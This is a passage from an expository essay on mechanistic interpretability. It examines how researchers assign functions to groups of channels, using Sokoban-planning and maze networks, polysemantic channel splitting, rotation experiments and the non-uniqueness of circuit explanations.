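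Most of the channels encode moves that the network will make later. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. Twenty channels for boxes and 10 for the player each encode one direction, and 29 more combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight encode the next move and 21 have no clear label.

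A path consists of active squares in these channels, each pointing to the next. But two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, for roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, for moves up to about 50 steps ahead. If the first box has to move right from a square and the second later has to move down from it, a short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel there until the first box has passed. The "down" move then transfers from the long-term to the short-term channel.

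### How the kernels extend a plan

The encoder marks the start and end of a possible path, and kernels between path channels fill in the squares between them. A box pushed right lands on the next square, where it can be pushed right again, so a forward kernel passes activity in a box-right channel one square to the right. A backward kernel passes it one square to the left, from the target towards the box.

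Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the sixth. It has to be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. If the encoder marks the first and last of these pushes and the kernels simply copy each mark to its neighbour, the box-right channel changes as follows:

$$(1,0,0,0,1)\ \to\ (1,1,0,1,1)\ \to\ (1,1,1,1,1)$$

Two convolutions complete the path, whereas extending it only from the box would take three. The real kernels have graded weights and also feed other channels. For example, weaker "turn" kernels pass activity from box-right to box-down, so a path can turn a corner, but it continues straight more readily. Signals from walls and targets stop the path from extending.

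The kernels encode how each move changes a box's position, which a planning program needs to know, although nobody gave the network a model of the game. They also connect the box's path to the player's. To push a box down, the player has to stand one square above it, and the kernel from a box-down channel to a player-down channel shifts the activity up by one square. Other channels pick out the planned move at the player's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the final network reads it. This chain from the plan for a box to the player's next move comes close to meeting the working definition of a deep circuit.

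### Choosing between paths

Often two paths are equally good, for example down and then right, or right and then down. The network settles on one because the kernels between short-term channels of different directions are mostly negative, so each direction suppresses the others on the same square. As a simplified case, let each of two channels lose half of the other's value on every update, and let negative results count as zero. If "down" starts at 1 and "right" at 0.8, the values change like this:

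$$(1,\ 0.8)\ \to\ (0.6,\ 0.3)\ \to\ (0.45,\ 0)$$

The slightly stronger direction wins, and nothing then suppresses it. In the real network the channels also reinforce themselves, so the winner doesn't fade. To test the suppression, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths and set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both paths then stayed active. This is good evidence about the wiring because the test removes the links but leaves the channels in place.

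The network can also abandon a path that leads nowhere. Wall squares produce negative activations in the path channels, and the kernels that extend a plan also pass these back along the path. This weakens the path until an alternative replaces it. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive in one level, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by separating the cases.

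Another experiment shows that the network does not measure path length directly. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished paths in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path because it reached the target with higher activation. In normal play, the network tends to choose short paths mainly because they connect first.

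### Checking the labels

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by watching them during play, then tested the labels in several ways. They fitted each channel's activations to 17 known quantities, five describing the current board and twelve describing what the network did next. Because many channels store their values a square or two away from the place they refer to, the researchers tried every shift of up to two squares and kept the one that fit best.

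For box channels, the correlation between the fitted and actual activations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 when the fit used only the current board. These channels must therefore reflect future moves as well as the current position. For channels that combine directions, the average was 0.48, not far above the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these numbers as lower bounds because the fit can't capture paths that the network evaluated and discarded. Even so, the evidence for the combined channels' labels is much weaker than for the box channels' labels.

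A second test was to change the plan. On 10,000 moves from real games, the researchers edited the channels according to their labels so that the player would make a different move. The table shows how often this worked, next to earlier results with linear probes trained to predict moves:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
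| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for player moves | 20.7% |

The top two figures are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than the 86.3% for box channels, because the channels behind them feed almost directly into the output, while an edit to a box channel has to pass through the rest of the chain. Player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the researchers didn't exclude moves on which it was. They say the probes scored lower because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with a move.

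To test each group of channels as a whole, Taufeeque and colleagues removed its long-term memory but left its immediate computations intact, by replacing its activations with those of a network that had started with a blank memory one observation earlier. When they did this to all 59 path channels, the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. For the 37 other channels, it fell by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which gave a drop of 41.3%.

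In this control, the random sets contained 63% of the path channels and caused 72% of the damage. The damage would have been slight if the remaining 22 channels could fully stand in for the others, so on this measure at least, having several channels for each direction doesn't provide much backup. The researchers give two other reasons for having several. One is the division into short-term and long-term channels. The other is speed, since a kernel can move information only one square at a time, but path channels in every layer let a plan grow by several squares per move.

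They also looked for the same structure in four networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic search identified path channels by how well they predicted moves, and found 28 to 36 in each network, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had kernels that extend plans forwards and backwards, and most had the pattern of suppression between directions, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run.

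### What remains unexplained

The researchers found no clear function for 21 of the 96 channels. They think that these channels influence the player's moves only through the short-term path channels, but some of them seem to matter on difficult levels. When several boxes need moving, the network sometimes pushes one part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, which saves steps. The researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes alters the plan for no apparent reason.

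The individual kernels are also less regular than the description suggests. The regular patterns come from correcting for the shifts and then averaging over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues displayed every kernel between box-down channels separately, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The average could hide other functions, or the individual kernels could be parts of a computation that works only as a whole. Deleting the kernels between competing directions tested one part of the account, but there is no comparable test for every kernel that extends a plan.

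The account did lead to a successful repair, though. The network was trained on 10×10 boards and failed on some much larger ones because the activity in its path channels faded as a plan grew longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 sustained this activity, and the network then solved one of these levels at sizes up to 40×40, where before it had failed at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. Raising the weights could have helped for some other reason, but the visible recovery of the path makes that less likely.

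### How the two groups compare

The two studies differ most in their evidence about wiring. Mini and colleagues identified the eleven cheese-tracking channels by their responses and didn't trace the kernels that lead into or out of them. All eleven are in one layer, so they are at most one node of a deep circuit. The Sokoban channels span three layers, and the kernels between them explain what the group does, even if many individual kernels don't fit the pattern.

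The cheese-tracking channels clearly respond alike, but the Sokoban channels don't, because box-right and box-down suppress each other on the same square. A method that groups channels by positive correlation might well separate them. The Sokoban channels are closer to a family, but unlike with the curve detectors, the task requires them in combination, since a path with a corner uses at least two of them.

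In the maze network, editing eleven channels works somewhat better than editing one, which shows that the others contribute. Mini and colleagues didn't remove them both one at a time and together, which would have shown how far they can replace one another. The Sokoban study compares groups of equal size and is more convincing evidence of a joint effect.

Neither group is entirely specific. The cheese-tracking channels affect the mouse's behavior even when the cheese stays in the same place. The path channels affect the Sokoban network's ability to solve puzzles far more than the other channels do, but they make up 61% of the hidden channels, so calling them a planning unit comes close to calling the whole network one. Labels for single channels, such as "box-right", are more specific than the function of the group.

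### Why labels are easier to check in a grid

In both games, a program can read the contents of every square at every step and record the moves that follow, so it can compare a proposed label with a channel's activations on thousands of levels. By contrast, Cammarata had to label hundreds of images by hand for a single curve detector in InceptionV1.

A game also lets researchers control one feature at a time. Mini and colleagues could generate any number of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the same place and everything else different. This is harder with photographs, because removing a dog from a picture means filling the gap, and the network may react to the filling. The effect of an intervention is also easier to judge in a game, because researchers can predict the route that a false cheese position would produce, whereas a change in a class score could have many causes.

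These advantages have limits. The 17 quantities in the Sokoban study could confirm only labels that the researchers had thought of. Labels based on future moves were also not enough without the edits, because a channel can predict a move perfectly while only copying a decision made elsewhere. Games can also confound two explanations, as photographs can. In the training mazes, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so no amount of data from those mazes could have shown whether the mouse was heading for the cheese or the corner.

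## Whether a group can be given a single function

Even a successful intervention leaves open what a group of channels is for. The maze mouse followed false marks in its cheese-tracking channels, but it would have done so whether they represent a goal or only a position. To claim that a group has one function, a researcher needs an argument with five premises:

1. The members of the group share a response that someone can describe.
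2. The description covers nearly all of the group's activity, not only the strongest.
3. Changing the group changes the behaviour that the description predicts.
4. Changing the group changes little else.
5. No other group and no other description fits as well.

The conclusion is that the described job is the group's function, meaning the part it plays in the network's computation. The criteria for a channel group already include shared response, causal effect and specificity. This conclusion also requires coverage and uniqueness, which are the hardest to meet.

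Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that any description of what a component does is a hypothesis until someone has tested its predictions. They complain that researchers have often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

### Strong activations and weak ones

Most descriptions of a channel start from the images that activate it most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues list several faults in this method. People tend to see their own concepts in the examples, even if the network uses unfamiliar ones. Annotators also gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The strongest examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction.

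Automatic labels can have the same weakness. Network Dissection, the method that introduced the Broden images, compares the highest 0.5% of each channel's activations with labelled areas. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) counts a channel as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union exceeds 0.04. If the concept and the channel's strongest activations each cover 100 positions, an overlap of eight positions is enough. The best bus and aeroplane detectors score above 0.25, which would require an overlap of more than 40 positions in this example.

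The low threshold is reasonable for comparing networks, since Zhou and colleagues found that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order, but it is weak support for a claim about what one channel does. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted the automatic labels 71% of the time and labels written by people 91% of the time. But the raters also saw only the patches that activated each channel most strongly.

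Weak activations can make up most of what a channel passes on. Suppose a channel has the value 10 at 0.5% of positions, 0.2 at half of them and zero elsewhere. The strong activations contribute 0.05 to its average and the weak ones 0.1, so a description based only on the strongest examples leaves out two thirds of that average.

Curve detectors are a real example. After all their tests, Olah and colleagues conclude only that anything else that activates the detectors must be rare or produce weaker activations. This careful conclusion does not rule out the rare or weak activity that the second premise is about.

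Weak activity in one channel may have no effect on later layers, but weak activity in several channels can add up. If the next channel has a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1, a single input of 0.2 has no effect, but ten such inputs add up to 2 and produce an output of 1. A direct test would therefore set every value below some cut-off to zero in all the members together, leave the strong values unchanged and measure how much the later layers change. If they hardly change, the description can leave out the weak activity.

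### A car signal in dog channels

Polysemantic channels are a more serious problem, because their second response may be useful to the network. In InceptionV1, the car detector in mixed4c passes its signal to channels in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Anyone who grouped those channels by the images that activate them most strongly would probably call them a dog group, and would miss what they do when the image contains a car.

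A small example shows how two such channels can carry both signals. Let a dog produce the activations (4, 3) and a car (1, 2), so that each channel responds more strongly to dogs. Two channels in the next layer can combine them as follows:

$$\text{dog}=2p-q,\qquad \text{car}=-3p+4q$$

The two weighted combinations give 5 and 0 for a dog, and 0 and 5 for a car. When a dog and a car are both present, the activations are (5, 5) and both combinations give 5. The pair of channels has two functions, while each weighted combination has one.

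This example has as many channels as features, so the features can be separated exactly. In superposition, the separation would be only approximate. The car detector evidence also comes from a single circuit, and Olah and colleagues only presume that the network mixes the signals to save channels for more important tasks.

A shared response isn't enough to define a group of channels as one functional unit. The dog channels share a response that can be described, but the description doesn't cover everything they do. The remedy is to assign functions to weighted combinations of channels, or to split the channels.

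### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the second route. They assume that two unrelated concepts in one channel will usually reach it from different channels in the layer before. First they look for channels that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two classes. For each class t, they then calculate how much every earlier channel i contributes to the chosen channel c, averaged over the class's images:

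$$r_i(t)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t} a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial c(x)}{\partial a_i(x)}$$

Here, a is the earlier channel's activation, and the method sums the product over all positions. The channel counts as polysemantic for a pair of classes if the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists is below 0.5.

To split it, they sort its incoming weights into those that matter mainly for one class, those that matter mainly for the other, and the rest. Calling these w₁, w₂ and wₛ, the original weights are

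$$w=(w_1+w_s)+(w_2+w_s)-w_s$$

Each bracket becomes a new channel, and the last term becomes a residual channel that cancels the double counting. Suppose a picture of a clock contributes 10 through w₁, nothing through w₂ and 1 through wₛ. The new channels are then 11 and 1, and the residual is 1, so the total is 11 + 1 − 1 = 11, as before. The network's output stays the same as long as no ReLU acts before the three are added.

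Hesse and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists of contributions have a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to clocks much as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Feature visualisations became clearer, although the one for the clock channel still showed faint cauliflower patterns.

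Splitting the channels clearly separated the two classes of images. Averaged over all the splits, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on images of its own class, and the second had 125%. On images of the other class, the averages in the paper's table are −21% for the first channel and −9% for the second, but the paper's text has them the other way round. The table is probably right, because the two parts should add up to the original activation, and its figures total 105% and 104% for the two classes, compared with 93% and 116% for those in the text.

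PURE, an earlier method that Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, also separates a channel's meanings by the circuits that lead to them. As Hesse and colleagues describe it, PURE clusters the circuits active on different images, with one cluster for each concept. It can identify the concept behind a given activation, but it creates no new channels, so tools such as feature visualisation can't easily be applied to the result. The explicit split allows these tools to be used, but it handles only two classes at a time.

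Even after a successful split, the new channels may still share a third meaning. If the original channel also responds to zebras through the weights in wₛ, both new channels will too. The evaluation could not detect this because it used only images of the two classes being separated. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on class labels may suit late layers better than early ones, and that they tried only one set of thresholds.

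Different inputs don't always mean different functions, which is also true of the sub-circuits that Hamblin and colleagues separated by pruning. The method could count a channel for animals as polysemantic if its evidence for cats and its evidence for dogs came from different earlier channels.

### Are channels the right parts?

If meanings often belong to combinations, it may seem arbitrary to start from channels at all. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They replaced the channels with 256 random mixtures by rotating the activation space:

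$$r=Qf(x)$$

Multiplying f(x), the list of channel activations at one position, by a random rotation Q mixes the channels without losing information, since multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers the original activations. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the channels did, whereas they should have matched about as many if all directions were equally meaningful. Partial rotations reduced the number of matches by less.

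The rotation did not make the layer less useful. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it twice, and accuracy reached 51.9% when they trained on the original activations and 51.7% when they trained on rotated ones. A network's accuracy therefore does not indicate whether its channels have separate meanings.

This result conflicts with an older finding that random combinations of channels look just as meaningful as single channels. The experiment suggests that looking only at the strongest examples can hide the difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a random combination looked highly consistent, but the combination overlapped less with the labels across the whole dataset than single channels did.

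The ReLU gives a network a reason to prefer channels. In a purely linear network, the next layer could undo any rotation, so no set of directions would be special. A ReLU applies its threshold to each channel separately. Suppose feature a has the value 1, feature b has the value 0.3, which is only noise, and each channel subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU. With one feature per channel, the results are 0.5 and 0, and the noise is gone. Now let the channels hold mixtures instead:

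$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\approx0.92,\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\approx0.49$$

After the same threshold, u is about 0.42 and v is 0. Rotating back gives about 0.30 for both features, so the signal and the noise are indistinguishable. Training can therefore benefit from lining features up with channels.

Training conditions can weaken this preference. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps the network rotate its directions more easily as it learns.

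Defenders of superposition can reply that the experiment compares channels only with random directions. Channels can match concepts much better than random directions do and still fall short of the best directions. Fong and Vedaldi found that learned combinations of channels matched most concepts better than any single channel did. If superposition is right, a network with more channels should also need to share them less. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer to 768 channels. Accuracy was similar, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not significantly increase that number further, so a shortage of channels may explain some of the mixing but probably not all of it.

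Replacing channels with learned directions creates other problems. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a larger sparse autoencoder may split a feature for cats into features for Siamese and Persian cats, and it is not clear which level is right. The directions also depend on the data used to find them, and they describe activations instead of the mechanism that produces them. In GPT-4, replacing the activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions made predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This result is from a language model, but the question of how finely to divide a feature applies equally to images.

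### Effects that normal operation never produces

The third premise calls for an intervention, but intervening on a direction can produce the predicted effect by a route the network doesn't normally use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recall a debate in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways.

Suppose channel p is 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, but no later channel uses it. Channel q is always 0, and the output equals q. A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1)/√2 represents dogs. On a picture without a dog, both channels are 0. Copying only the component along this direction from a picture with a dog changes the activations to (½, ½), and the output rises to ½. The intervention has worked, although without it the output is 0 whether or not the picture contains a dog. Copying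 both channels in full gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the network. That is fair if the aim is control, but it doesn't support a claim about what the direction does when the network runs normally. In convolutional networks, researchers can guard against the problem by patching whole channels as well as directions, and by checking whether the altered activations resemble any that real images produce.

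A correct prediction can also be too easy to make. Removing two channels that detect different things can stop the same move, as the arithmetic of joint ablation showed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using an explanation to predict unusual failures or to build a replacement part by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the curve detectors. A vague description is less likely to pass these tests by luck.

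### Channels that serve several circuits

The fourth premise, that changing the group changes little else, conflicts with a network's reuse of its parts. Such reuse is common in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. In another model, the heads identified for one kind of reasoning step kept more than 90% of the accuracy on other kinds.

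A group with many uses can still have a specific function. This is true of the curve detectors if their function is to indicate the orientation of curves. Finding that their removal impairs something that doesn't involve curves, such as the detection of colour contrast, would count against that description.

A description of a group's function can always be made broader. "Helps to recognise objects" would fit the results of almost any experiment on an image classifier. A description is informative only if it states beforehand which abilities will get worse when the group is cut and which won't. Rajaram and colleagues could do this with pairs of objects, because cutting the circuit for one object should not have affected pairs without that object, and it didn't.

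Broadening the description also doesn't help with a channel such as 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts, because the two have no useful description in common. Each of its functions belongs to the channel together with some of its outgoing kernels, so the working definition of a deep circuit includes the weights.

### Rival descriptions of one group

A group may pass all these tests and still have competing descriptions. Olah and colleagues note that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated despite important differences. Sharkey and colleagues mention networks that identify elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A "fish" channel could therefore be detecting fingers. New images can settle such cases. For example, pictures of fish in water and of hands without fish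 would show whether the channel responds to fish or to fingers.

Choosing between rival explanations is harder when they make the same predictions on every available input. Méloux and colleagues asked how often this happens. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and they call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate passes the tests researchers apply.

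One experiment used a fully connected network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It was trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. The network was small enough to run every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them performed the task perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate to every unit. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, A and B. Its value is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the inputs are 1. The unit computes "A or B" if values above ½ count as true, and "A and B" if only values above 1½ do. The activations don't favour either reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

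Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two ways of computing XOR:

$$(A\lor B)\land\neg(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(A\land\neg B)\lor(\neg A\land B)$$

For each algorithm, they searched for units whose activations could represent its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if swapping in activations from other inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A causal test that many researchers would accept as strong evidence supported two different accounts of the same network.

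As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of candidate interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

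Méloux and colleagues also tested a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. The full network must have at least that many if its earlier part contains any valid circuit.

These counts can overstate the number of mechanisms, because a search through all subnetworks can count two circuits separately even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which constrain a label very little. A convolutional channel has a value at every position of every image, and a label such as "curve at this angle" has to fit all of them. A channel should therefore have far fewer rival interpretations, although nobody can list them in a network the size of InceptionV1.

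The problem of rival groups carries over more directly. In the earlier example with two halved copies of channel A, a circuit that keeps only the first copy and one that keeps only the second always score the same. The texture channels behind the high-low frequency detectors are another case, because they form one group or two depending on the factorisation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Rival circuits are usually not that closely matched. They may predict the same outputs for the whole network but different effects from removing a particular channel. Researchers who want a unique explanation can use such differences to choose between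 circuits, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for every part an explanation leaves out. They don't think simply choosing the smallest circuit will solve the problem.

### Many circuits for one computation

The "phantom specialization" described earlier comes from tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues on language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency and added a mixed control condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

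The search tested connections one at a time, much as Żukowska and colleagues did, using replacement values from a text in which the five words do not recur. The resulting circuits looked slightly specialised, because the share of common connections was higher for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands, though only by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

The clearest evidence that a circuit isn't unique comes from repeating the search with the same kind of words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet circuits performed almost equally well on the texts from another search, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy.

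The researchers also tested whether the models represent common and rare words differently. They copied the activations at one layer from one text into another, using words from either the same frequency band or different ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. This supports the view that a single mechanism handles all the bands.

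Another part of the evidence is weaker than it appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues added what they call band-specific connections to the core shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the matching band and by 0.733 on the others, 97% as much. But these increases equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and they attribute most of that gap to connections shared by three or four conditions. It would not be surprising if shared connections helped in several bands.

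The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers could not construct a comparison case with two different mechanisms. They tried a reversed copying task, but the models got none of it right. It is therefore uncertain how different two mechanisms would have to be for all of the researchers' tests to detect the difference.

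In the study, when the researchers kept only the selected connections of the shared core, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, it rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. Keeping a channel in a convolutional network normally means keeping all its outgoing kernels, so a group of channels can seem complete because information is flowing through kernels that the explanation leaves out.

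Such interchangeable circuits may be more common in some architectures than in others, and one copying task isn't enough to predict how common they are in convolutional networks. In a transformer, every component can pass information to any later one through a shared stream, which provides many alternative routes. InceptionV1 has no such stream, so its channels can reach later blocks only through the next block. A ResNet is more like a transformer, because its skip connections carry activations past a block unchanged.

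Andrade and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for two image categories. Low overlap shows that there are two mechanisms only if the circuits from repeated searches for one category overlap much more, and if each circuit does poorly on the other category's images.

### What one can still claim

An argument for a single function can fail at one premise and still support something narrower:

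| Where the argument fails | Claim that survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The members have no common response | The decision depends on these channels together | Snow, mountain, tree and house channels in recognising ski resorts |
| The description fits only strong activity | When strongly active, the channel signals this | Curve detector 3b:379 |
| Interventions fail, or nobody has tried them | The group carries information about this | Weighted groups that decode a concept in Net2Vec |
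| Changing the group affects much else | The group contributes to this | Cheese-tracking channels in the maze network |
| Another group does equally well | This group is one sufficient circuit for this | Copying circuits in language models |

"Contributes to" is the easiest of these claims to make, but it can mean almost nothing, because most channels in a network probably contribute a little to most outputs. The claim needs a measured effect and a comparison with other groups of the same size, as in the Sokoban study.

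"Sufficient for" doesn't imply "necessary for", which takes a separate experiment to show.

Any of these claims may need the qualification "on these inputs". For channel 73 of the maze network, "the cheese is to the right" was accurate in mazes like those used in training, but leaving out that limit would have been a mistake.
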